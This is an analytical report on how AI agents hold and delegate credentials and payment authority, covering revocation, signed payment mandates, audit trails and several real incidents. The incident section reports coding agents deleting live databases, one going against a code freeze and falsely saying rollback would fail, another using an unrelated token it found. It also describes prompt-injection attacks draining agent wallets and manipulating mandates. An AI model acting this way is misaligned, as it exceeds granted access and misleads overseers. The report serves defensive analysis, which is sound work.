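Suppose a customer cancels the household agent's access after it has delegated work to a meal planner, which has delegated work to a price checker. The cancellation must also reach those two agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) find in *AI Identity* that OAuth is poorly suited to such chains. The problem is worst with tokens that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting a server. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved because there is no clear way to notify everyone further down the chain.

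Short-lived tokens offer less protection when agents can issue tokens to each other. Suppose each token lasts five minutes. The household agent could issue one to the meal planner just before its own expired, and the meal planner could do the same for the price checker. The price checker's token might then work for almost 15 minutes after the customer canceled the household agent's access. A rule that no token can outlast the one it came from would reduce this to five minutes.

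An agent's authority can also depend on a regular signal. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a design called Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent agent must keep proving that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their authority after a limited time. For example, if the parent had to send a signal every 30 seconds and two missed signals ended the authority, the agents below it would stop in about a minute. However, a brief network failure could also stop agents that were doing nothing wrong.

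Sometimes the customer should withdraw only part of an agent's authority. If the meal planner also works for the customer's spouse, canceling its credential would end both jobs. *VERA* (2026) proposes revoking the link between two agents instead. The meal planner would lose the authority it got from the customer's agent but keep what it got from the spouse's. Ordinary certificate systems can't do this because they cancel an agent's identity rather than its link to another agent.

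Work already under way can also continue after an agent's authority is revoked. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a delegated agent may keep working after its parent changes plans, and that a queued action may go ahead after the user has withdrawn approval. If the meal planner has scheduled Friday's order with the grocer, the grocer will deliver it unless someone also cancels the order.

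### Ending access and ending authority

Revoking a credential and withdrawing legal authority are separate acts, and a customer can easily do one without the other. Suppose the customer cancels the agent's bank token but never tells the operator or the grocer that the arrangement is over. The agent is still signed in at the grocer and orders $120 of food with the customer's saved credit card. The customer has removed one way of paying, but the agent's instructions still stand, and the grocer has no reason to doubt the order.

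An agent's token can also keep working after its authority has ended. For example, the customer types "stop buying groceries" into the chat, but a software fault causes the agent to place another order. The instruction probably ended any authority to shop, but the grocer didn't know about it. The customer may well have to pay the grocer and take the matter up with the operator.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody properly manages the gap between a customer withdrawing an agent's authority and companies learning of it. An agent may deal with thousands of companies, and a customer can't write to them all. Blycha and colleagues propose a public register of agents, linked to software at each company that would refuse a revoked credential. The register would record when the customer withdrew the authority and when each company's system received notice,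 so a court could see how long the gap lasted.

The paper promotes its authors' own architecture and lists testing it as future work. It also accepts that a contract can make a register entry count as notice only between the parties who sign it. Legislation would have to extend this to everyone else. Such a law seems reasonable for a large bank or shop that could check the register automatically, but it would be harsher on a market trader with a card reader.

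For now, a customer who wants to be sure should revoke the credential with the account provider, tell the operator in writing, cancel pending orders, and remove saved cards from any shop the agent can still access. A dated copy of the messages is also worth keeping because it could affect who pays for later purchases.

### How much an agent can spend before it stops

The possible loss, or exposure, is the smaller of these two amounts:

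- the spending rate multiplied by the total of the time to notice the problem and the time for the withdrawal to take effect
- the balance the agent can reach, or an enforced limit if that is lower

The table applies this to one household. In this example, a thief takes control of the household's agent on a Monday and spends $100 a minute. The bank account holds $20,000 and receives no further deposits. Under the other three arrangements, the agent gets a new $500 limit or a $500 top-up every Monday. No second check blocks the payments, and the household recovers none of the money.

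The times given here for withdrawing an agent's authority are invented but plausible. Getting the bank to freeze the account takes the customer 30 minutes, waiting for the last access token to expire takes 10 minutes, freezing a prepaid card in an app takes 1 minute, and getting the operator to stop spending from the pool takes 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Time to take effect | Spending without a cap, if noticed after one hour | Cap | Exposure if noticed after one hour | Exposure if noticed on the fourth Sunday |
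|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | 30 minutes | $9,000 | $20,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Scoped token | 10 minutes | $7,000 | $500 a week | $500 | $2,000 |
| Funded account | 1 minute | $6,100 | $500 balance, topped up weekly | $500 | $2,000 |
| Pooled holding | 15 minutes | $7,500 | $500 share, topped up weekly | $500 | $2,000 |

At $100 a minute, the thief reaches a $500 cap in five minutes. Few customers would notice and react that quickly, so the speed of revocation hardly matters for a household with a low limit. With a shared login, the thief takes 200 minutes to empty the account, and the speed of revocation matters until then.

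The exposure under the three capped arrangements depends on when the theft starts. If it began on a Saturday and lasted just as long, it would span five allowances and could cost $2,500. The funded account has one advantage if the customer tops it up by hand, because a customer who notices the balance is gone will probably stop adding money. The exposure is then $500, however long it takes to withdraw the agent's access.

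When customers' money is pooled, the cap on what a thief can take depends on the operator's ledger. If the thief takes over one customer's agent, the ledger should limit the loss to $500. But if the thief steals the operator's own credentials, the ledger may not prevent the loss of the whole $50 million pool.

Revocation speed matters much more to a company whose agent has a $500,000 limit. Suppose a hijacked agent spends $1,000 a minute and the company notices after five minutes. If the agent has just received a one-hour access token at that point and the company can't cancel it, the company could lose $65,000. It could lose $10,000 with a five-minute token and $5,000 with introspection.

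None of these caps helps much with small, steady mistakes. An agent that overpaid by $5 a day would waste $1,825 in a year without coming near a $500 weekly limit, and only someone who compared prices would notice.

### Payments that are already final

Revocation stops future payments, but it can't recover one that is already final. When a payment becomes final depends on how the agent paid:

- After a shop has received approval for a card payment, it can usually collect the money even if the customer then cancels the card. The shop may agree to cancel the order if it hasn't shipped the goods, and the customer may be able to dispute the charge.
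- A customer can generally cancel a wire transfer only if the bank has time to act before it accepts the instruction. After that, the bank has to agree, and the recipient's bank may have to as well.
- On FedNow and RTP, the main American networks for instant bank payments, money arrives within seconds and the sender can't reverse it. The sender's bank can only ask for it back.
- Nobody can undo a stablecoin transfer once the blockchain has confirmed it. Some issuers can freeze coins at the thief's address, but the customer can't make them do so.

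After the customer shuts down the wallet's signing service, a seller can still submit any unexpired x402 payment authorization that the agent has already signed. These authorizations should therefore last for seconds or minutes, not days.

Delaying payments can help more than revoking access faster. In the first shared-login example, the thief sends $9,000 in 90 minutes. If the bank held every payment to a new recipient for two hours, none of the money would have left by the time the freeze took effect, and the customer could get all of it back. The delay would irritate someone who needed to pay a plumber on the spot, but it would rarely affect grocery payments, since most households use the same few shops.

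### Which arrangement stops fastest

Someone monitoring an agent can withdraw its authority fastest if it uses a scoped token that the bank checks at every use, or a wallet whose signing service does the same. The bank or signing service can then refuse the agent's next request. A prepaid card is about as fast if the customer can freeze it in an app. Withdrawal is slower with a self-contained token, which works until it expires, and with a session key on a blockchain, which works until the blockchain processes its removal.

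When nobody is watching, a funded account without automatic top-ups is the safest, because it runs out of money by itself. Most households probably aren't watching most of the time, since people use agents so that they don't have to. With a pooled holding, an honest operator with working systems can stop the agent quickly, but the customer has no other way to stop it. A shared login does badly whether or not anyone is watching, because it has no low limit and the customer may not know whether changing the password has worked.

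A fairly simple test would replace the invented times with measured ones. A researcher could set an agent to send one cent every second to an account the researcher owns, revoke its access as a customer would, and count the payments that still go through. Repeating this at different banks, brokers and wallet companies would show the usual delay and the longest one. The researcher should also test chains of two and three agents, and check whether a session stays open after a password change.

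The time people take to notice a problem is harder to measure than the time revocation takes, and it probably matters more. Banks and operators could publish the time between an agent's first disputed payment and the customer's report, and how much the agent spent in between. If most customers notice within minutes, perhaps because their phones alert them to each payment, faster revocation would save a lot of money where limits are high. If most take days, lower limits and smaller balances would save more than faster revocation.

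## Tracing an action back to a person, an agent and an instruction

Suppose the household customer finds a $480 supermarket charge for a games console and complains that they asked for groceries. Whoever investigates has to answer five questions:

1. Which agent bought the console, if an agent bought it at all?
2. Who was it acting for?
3. What permission did it have?
4. What had the customer told it to do?
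5. Did the purchase match that instruction?

Good account records can answer the first three questions. The fourth requires the customer's conversation with the agent, and the fifth requires judgment. If the customer had written "get what we need for Sam's birthday", a console might have been a reasonable purchase.

### One purchase, four sets of records

If an agent uses the customer's login to buy a console from a supermarket, the bank's log shows the customer signing in and paying. An unfamiliar data center address might suggest an agent, but it wouldn't show which one. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, warns that a service may be unable to tell an agent in the customer's own browser from the customer. In that case, the bank can't rule out that the customer bought the console and regretted it.

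If an agent pays with a scoped token that has "sub" and "act" fields, the bank's log identifies both the customer and the agent. The bank can also look up what the customer permitted, such as spending up to $500 a week at grocery stores. But it can't see which items the agent bought, so it wouldn't know if one of them was a game console.

The issuer of a prepaid card knows who registered it. If the customer gave the number only to the agent, the agent probably made the purchase, but the customer could have typed in the number themselves, and a thief's purchases would look the same.

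When an operator pools its customers' holdings, outside records identify only the operator. The operator's own ledger has to show which customer's agent bought the console, and the operator may have to pay if the agent was at fault.

| Question | Shared login | Scoped token | Funded account | Pooled holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Operator's log | Bank's log, if the token identifies the agent | Issuer's log, by inference | Operator's ledger |
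| For whom? | Bank's log | Bank's log | Issuer's registration record | Operator's ledger |
| What permission? | Operator's settings | Bank's record of the grant | Balance and card settings | Operator's rules |
| What instruction? | Operator's chat log | Operator's chat log | Operator's chat log | Operator's chat log |
| Did they match? | Chat log and shop's receipt | Chat log and shop's receipt | Chat log and shop's receipt | Chat log and shop's receipt |

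The customer's complaint is about the last two rows, where the choice of arrangement makes no difference.

Even the chat log may not show why the agent made a purchase. If a recipe page contained hidden instructions to buy a console, the investigator needs the page as the agent saw it, but the page's owner may have changed it since. Running the agent again won't establish the cause, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. The operator would have to save what the agent read as well as what the customer typed.

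### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches some of this evidence to the payment. The April 2026 version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

When the customer is present, a purchase works like this:

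1. The shop signs the final basket and its price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates and includes a hash of the signed basket, a short code that changes if anything in the basket changes.
3. A trusted screen, which no language model may run, shows the customer the purchase and asks for approval.
4. The customer's credential signs the mandates, or the operator signs them with a key that the shop and payment companies have agreed to trust.
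5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment mandate, and the shop checks the checkout mandate.
6. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates contain the same hash, so nobody can use the customer's approval of a $60 grocery basket to pay for a $480 console. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, also requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signed basket, so the signature on the mandate also covers the shop's signature.

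The choice in step 4 affects the strength of the evidence. A signature from the customer's own credential is evidence that the customer approved the purchase. A signature from the operator's key is evidence that the operator recorded an approval, which is weaker evidence if the operator is a party to the dispute.

If the customer won't be present, they approve an "open" mandate in advance. It sets limits, such as one order of up to $500 from a particular supermarket, and includes the agent's public key. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for the actual basket. An investigator can check that the customer authorized this agent and that the basket was within the limits. If the limits listed which groceries were permitted, the shop should have refused the console, but if they specified only a shop and a maximum price, the console would be within them.

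In a dispute, the investigator collects the mandates and receipts, recalculates the hashes and checks that they match. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how an investigator can get them. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, such as the household agent passing its mandate to a meal planner.

### What a valid signature leaves out

Wagman accepts that signed mandates are necessary but argues that they can't show whether the agent understood the customer, acted in their interest or was free of outside incentives. She wants mandates to record the customer's priorities and the trade-offs they would accept, in a form an arbiter could later check without seeing all of the customer's private instructions. This would help with an instruction like "nothing nonrefundable" but less with "the usual snacks", which means little to someone who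 hasn't seen the household's past orders.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit the gap. In its example, a customer wants one camera for no more than $50. A dishonest shop claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorization for up to $80 and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who gets paid. A second agent should flag the differences, but after a careless update its instructions are to accept deviations that seem justified. The customer sees the higher limit, described as headroom, and approves it. The shop then charges $80 for the camera.

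Every signature in this example is valid, and the records would help the shop by showing that the customer agreed to $80. Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary software compare the mandate with the customer's original limit, and that the trusted screen show the exact maximum and any missing restriction. That should stop this trick if the software has an accurate record of the original limit.

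Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment. Seven of the 48 mainly concern accountability. For example, a marketplace can sign a sale in its own name and leave no sign of the seller that set the price and shipped the goods. No complete public AP2 deployment existed, so they built their own system to test the high-risk threats. Their results show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against real shops.

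### Identifying agents to shops

Card networks are also trying to help shops recognize agents. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a trusted directory. The signature covers the shop's web address and expires quickly, so a thief can't reuse it elsewhere. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives each one its own card tokens, so the card's issuer can see that an agent made the payment.

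With either scheme, the investigator would have evidence from a source other than the operator that an agent bought the console. Neither scheme shows whether the customer wanted one, and both depend on operators taking part. Loosemore notes that some cloud agents already sign their traffic while others act through the customer's browser. He therefore recommends limiting important actions and giving the customer a receipt, whether or not the software identifies itself. This seems right, because an agent can avoid a check on signed traffic by leaving its traffic unsigned.

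### What a public blockchain shows

If the agent paid with stablecoins, anyone can look up the sending and receiving addresses, the amount and the time on the blockchain. The operator can't alter this record later, so it is better evidence of payment than the operator's own ledger. If the customer used a spending permission, the investigator can also find the agent's address and spending limit there.

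An ordinary blockchain payment record doesn't contain the customer's name, the items bought or the instruction to the agent. Linking the address to a person usually takes help from the wallet company or the shop. If the customer and the agent use the same key, the record doesn't show which of them made a payment. A split key usually produces a single ordinary signature, so the blockchain doesn't show who took part in signing. With a pooled wallet, the blockchain shows only the operator's address.

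A wallet could add a hash of the order to the payment, so the shop could later prove which order the customer had paid for. But the hash could reveal a simple order, because an outsider could hash likely orders until one matched. AP2 reduces this risk by requiring shops to use a type of signature that differs each time, even for identical orders.

### Checking authority at the moment of payment

An investigator has less to reconstruct if the payment system checks the agent's authority just before each payment and records the result. ChainIT, which sells identity and payment software, proposes this in its Authority Protocol, described in *Provable Authority*.

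The protocol reserves part of the agent's allowance and also calculates a digest, or hash, of the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, amount, purpose and expiry. The policy decision, any human approval and the single-use payment credential all refer to that digest. Before sending the payment instruction, software at the payment system recalculates the digest from it and refuses the payment if the two digests differ.

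In the paper's example, a finance director and a colleague must both approve a $60,000 wire. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after the first approval, the digest changes and both must approve the new version. The system records each step permanently and adds later events, such as a refund, as new entries. An investigator could therefore see which rules applied at the time, even if the company had since changed them.

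ChainIT's executives wrote the paper and report no measurements. They acknowledge that the protocol can't stop an authorized person from being deceived about an invoice. The protocol also depends on accurate evidence and an uncompromised payment system.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, tested a narrower design at eBay. Their verifier sits between agents and shops. In addition to the mandate's signature and expiry date, it checks two things:

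- A hash of the task, agent, shop and permitted action must match the hash in the mandate, so nobody can redirect the mandate to another shop.
- A one-time number must be unused, so nobody can use the mandate twice.

In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks, while the full design stopped them all. The one-time number alone stopped repeated use at the same shop but not redirection, and the hash alone did the reverse. The full check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

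The verifier's list of used numbers took up about 12 megabytes after 100,000 payments. Lan and colleagues present this as evidence that storage stays small, but their storage test lasted only ten seconds. If the verifier kept each number for a minute, it would need about 72 megabytes at the same payment rate, which is still small.

The researchers built the design to stop these particular attacks, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The tests also predate AP2's April release, which added its own protection against repeated use. Lan and colleagues say their verifier can't catch an agent that an attacker has tricked into obtaining a valid mandate. The verifier could help show whether the supermarket charged twice for one console, but not whether the customer wanted the console.

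### The IETF's work on tracing delegation

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues would give every agent a unique identifier and keep the user's details in audit records. Other questions are still at an early stage. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes online meetings in September at which the IETF's OAuth group considered whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan cautions that the group has not necessarily adopted the proposals it discusses.

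The IETF's 127th meeting, held in San Francisco from November 14 to 20, included a session called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* defines as an initial discussion of a topic.

The IETF agenda for AUDIT set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter, which would define a working group's task. It ruled out presentations of proposed solutions. It also included talks on privacy and on the difference between logging, which records events, and auditing, which uses records to check whether those events should have happened. The planned examples covered ordinary users, companies setting up cloud services, and audits of audio and text. The audio and text example is closest to the problem of recovering the customer's instruction.

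*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes another session at the meeting, which discussed a problem similar to the one McGuinness raised about "client_id". An identifier can refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The supermarket can use the software's identity to find out which operator to call, but the operator needs the running copy's identity to find the conversation about the console.

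### The privacy cost

A stable identifier that helps investigators trace an agent also helps companies track the person it acts for. Flanagan worries that services could combine their records and learn what someone was trying to do as well as what they did. She imagines a traveler who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline needs some of this information, but nobody in the transaction needs all of it.

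She points out that an agent can prove it has authority without revealing who granted it. The supermarket may need to know that the agent can spend $480, but not which bank account the money comes from. AP2 similarly has agents share only the limits relevant to a purchase. The separate identifiers that South and colleagues suggest would also help, although shops could still match customers by their delivery addresses. A blockchain makes the problem worse, because a shop that learns who owns a wallet can look up every other payment from it.

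The instruction is the most useful evidence in the console dispute and often the most private. Deleting saved conversations protects customers but can also destroy that evidence. Aviv and colleagues include this loss among their 48 threats.

As a compromise, the operator could keep the conversation encrypted and send the bank only a hash of it when the agent pays. The hash should include a random number so that nobody can recover a short instruction by guessing. If the customer later disputed the purchase, they could release the conversation, and the bank could check that nobody had changed it since the payment. This wouldn't prove that the operator had recorded the conversation correctly.

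### Whether a separate account is easier to audit

Supporters of giving agents their own accounts say this makes agents easier to audit, and it does compared with a shared login, because the agent's purchases appear on a separate statement. Many companies could benefit. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys.

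A scoped token that identifies the agent provides most of this advantage too. The bank can filter its log to get the same list of purchases, and each entry also identifies the customer who granted the permission.

The records of a separate account can also fail to show who asked for a purchase. Suppose two parents and a teenager share the household agent, and the teenager asked for the console. The card statement shows that the agent bought it, but not who made the request. A scoped token might be more misleading, because its "sub" field would identify the parent who approved the weekly limit. In either design, the operator needs to give each request a number, record who made it, and attach the number to the payment. A separate account with request numbers would be easier to audit than a token without them.

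To compare the designs fairly, researchers could make 400 test purchases, 100 under each arrangement. They would divide each group equally among four causes: the customer bought the item and denied it, the agent misread an instruction, hidden text misled the agent, or a thief used the credential. Investigators who didn't know the cause would try to answer the five questions, first with only the bank's and shop's records and then with the operator's as well. The researchers should repeat the test with request numbers, and have a second team try to infer private facts about the households from the same records.

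If separate accounts let people trace actions correctly more often than scoped tokens did when both used request numbers, that would be a good argument for separate accounts. If the two did equally well, auditing would be no reason to prefer either. Operators could add evidence from real disputes by publishing how often they can produce the original instruction and how long it takes.

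## What has gone wrong with borrowed credentials and with held funds

Seven incidents between March 2025 and May 2026 show how agents' access has gone wrong outside the laboratory. In four, the agent or its operator had credentials for somebody else's systems, and in the other three the agent controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In each case, a company or developer involved has confirmed the main events, though not always the cause or the size of the loss.

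None of the incidents involved a household's bank account, and in the four credential cases companies lost data, not money. But the incidents show how far a thief or a mistaken agent could get, and what stopped them.

### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies connected Drift to other services, especially Salesforce, which stores customer records. Each connection used OAuth tokens, so Drift's servers held tokens for hundreds of companies.

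The break-in started months before anyone noticed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the security firm Mandiant found that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

From August 8 until at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves searched the copied records for passwords and cloud keys. People sometimes paste passwords into support requests, so a thief with a token that can only read support records may still get into other systems.

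Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens on August 20, 12 days after the first known misuse. But the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature, which they used on August 9 to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google had to cancel those tokens separately, which it announced on August 28. A company that uses an agent with ten services may likewise have to cancel the agent's access to each one separately.

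The email tokens did limit the damage, because the thieves could read only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed they were affected. The true number is probably between the two, since a company can have a token stolen without losing data, and some victims may not have disclosed that they were affected.

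Nobody can take back the copied records. The affected companies could only replace any passwords and keys they contained.

The chat agent's AI model played no part in the theft, so a vault that hid the tokens from it wouldn't have helped. Tying each token to a key, as FAPI does, might have helped, provided the thieves couldn't steal the keys from the same servers.

### One employee's "Allow All"

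Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for developers, lost data in April 2026 through an AI product it had never bought. Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) describes the product as an office suite whose agents could make presentations and take actions in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings apparently let an employee do this.

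Context AI found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment in March. It hired investigators, informed one customer, and shut down the environment and the product. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it, because the services that issued them still accept them.

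According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, which are settings that an app reads when it runs. The intruder decrypted the ones that customers hadn't marked as sensitive. Vercel classed these as "non-sensitive", but they could include database passwords and signing keys.

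Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers and later found a small number of others, but it gave no figures. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes. It told customers that they had to replace their exposed secrets and that deleting their accounts would not be enough. It closed the incident on October 16. Vercel also warned that the breach of Context AI's app might have affected hundreds of users across many organizations.

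The stolen Drift email tokens gave access only to the connected mailboxes, but the "Allow All" token helped a thief reach the secrets of companies that had probably never heard of Context AI.

### Two deleted databases

The next two cases did not involve theft. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing it on a project under a "code and action freeze", which meant nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

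The freeze was evidently just an instruction, since the agent could still write to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, Masad also promised Lemkin a refund.

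Lemkin got his data back, but the agent had wrongly told him that Replit's rollback feature wouldn't work, and a user who believed the agent might have given up.

The second deletion happened on April 24, 2026, at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, searched for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database, which was stored on that volume.

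Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he hadn't known it could delete data. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data within days, and Tom's Hardware also reported that Crane had it back. Railway kept separate disaster backups, which Crane couldn't see. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could cancel them, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface too, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

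Crane complained that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make this option obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Both may be partly right. Even a token limited to PocketOS's live environment would have covered the live database, unless Railway also let Crane limit it to domains.

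Both agents produced apologies afterwards, which the press quoted widely. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane's listed the safety rules it had broken. These statements are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what caused it.

It helped that somebody had kept a copy, but faster revocation would have made no difference in either case, because the damage was complete before anyone could react.

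### Three emptied wallets

On March 18, 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The ether was real, though it was kept in a "simulation wallet" that the agent used to build model portfolios.

The cause is partly in dispute. The Block described two malicious replies that prompted the agent to send the money. The agent's maintainer blamed a break-in at its control dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. Both accounts could be true if the thief used the dashboard to instruct the agent. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys to new servers. The Block reported no recovery of the money.

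In the second loss, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away cryptocurrency it held. On February 20, 2026, a developer known as Pash gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, and told it to make $1 million. According to ForkLog, strangers then created a joke cryptocurrency named after the agent and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. When a user on X asked the agent for four SOL, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, it sent the user all of its joke currency instead.

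SolanaFloor reported Pash's explanation that the agent had crashed because the name of one of its tools was too long, and that the crash had prevented it from saving its recent memory. After a restart, it still had its personality and long-term notes but had lost its record of its balance and where the coins had come from.

ForkLog valued the gift at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor's headline put it at $441,000, but the recipient reportedly sold the coins for about $40,000. Selling so many at once probably pushed down the price. Publicity later raised the price, and the coins would then have been worth almost $550,000. Any estimate of the total money lost by agents depends heavily on which of these values is counted.

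The third wallet was linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service that lets people trade cryptocurrency by posting on X, had created it automatically, as it does for every X account that interacts with the service. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet. In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to make Grok post a transfer instruction, and Bankr carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* valued the coins at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer.

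The attacker had first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which unlocked larger transfers. A stranger could therefore expand the agent's powers by sending it a token. To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of Bankr had ignored instructions from Grok, but its developers left the block out when they rewrote the software. They have since restored it.

Bankr's founder announced that about 80 percent of the money had been returned. At that day's price, that would leave about $35,000 missing. A group representing holders of the currency called the incident theft and said the attacker offered to return the money only after people found out who he was.

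Bankr also insisted that it didn't have custody of the wallet or hold its keys. But it signed and sent the transfer, so under the custody test for investment advisers, it would need a good explanation for that claim.

### The confused deputy

The Grok theft resembles a problem that Norm Hardy described in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company let customers use its computer to run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also had its own permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One customer gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

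The customer had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler had no way to indicate that this write was for the customer rather than the company.

Hardy argued for capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. Since they had none for the billing file, the trick would have failed. Capabilities would also stop the intern in the earlier payroll example.

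An agent that has only one user's authority can go wrong in a different way, as when the recipe page led the household agent to buy gift cards. If the bank checked whether the customer may buy gift cards, the purchase would pass. Requiring the agent to use the customer's permission doesn't help, because it already does. The bank needs either a narrower permission or some way to know that the recipe page prompted the purchase.

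Some engineers call both cases confused deputies, because in both an outsider exploits authority they don't have, but the cases need different remedies. Checking the requester's permission works when the agent has powers that the requester lacks. But when a page misleads an agent acting for its own user, the system has to limit what that user has delegated.

Prompt injection makes the second kind of failure possible. A language model receives its user's request and everything else it reads as text, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions to follow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests letting agents use outside information in their decisions without treating it as authorization. For example, a trusted directory could supply the address of a recipient the user had already approved, but a document the agent read couldn't add a new recipient.

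Grok was closer to Hardy's compiler. It answers almost anyone who writes to it on X, and the account it answered from also controlled a wallet. The attacker couldn't order Bankr to move Grok's coins, but he could ask Grok for a reply, and Bankr treated the reply as an order. Bankr correctly identified the account that sent the instruction, but an account that talks to the public should not also have been able to spend money.

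This is a particular danger for agents that have their own funds and serve many people. For a household agent that takes orders from one customer, the content it reads is a greater danger.

Only the Grok theft clearly depended on prompt injection, though the AIXBT theft may have too. The other five incidents came from stolen tokens, unwanted actions that no attacker prompted, or an agent that lost track of its balance. Defenses aimed only at prompt injection would have missed most of these incidents.

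### Experiments with limited permissions

Unlike the incidents, experiments can test whether the same agent does less harm with fewer permissions. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *AgentDojo*, a set of 97 simulated tasks such as answering email, booking travel and using online banking. They combined the tasks with planted instructions to make 629 attack cases.

In one defense, the model chose the tools it would need before it read any outside material, and the system removed the rest. An agent asked to summarize emails would then have no way to send one. This cut the success rate of attacks on an OpenAI model from more than half to about 7 percent. In about 17 percent of cases, however, the tools required for the honest task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs a payment tool, which is all an attacker needs to steal money.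 Today's models are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date, but this limitation should still apply.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026. One of them tested the Open Agent Passport, which checks each action against a policy before the agent can carry it out. Attackers succeeded 74.6 percent of the time without a strict policy and never with one. The result assumes that nobody has broken into the checking software. A policy can also block every attack by refusing nearly every action, so it matters how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

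Limits that developers write themselves do much worse. Another team collected 1,709 denylists (lists of commands an agent may not run) from public code. It used a language model to look for other ways to do what the blocked commands do, and tested them in an isolated environment. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed, depending on the type of workaround. OAuth scopes instead list what an agent may do, so there's less for the developer to forget. They can still be too broad, as PocketOS's token was.

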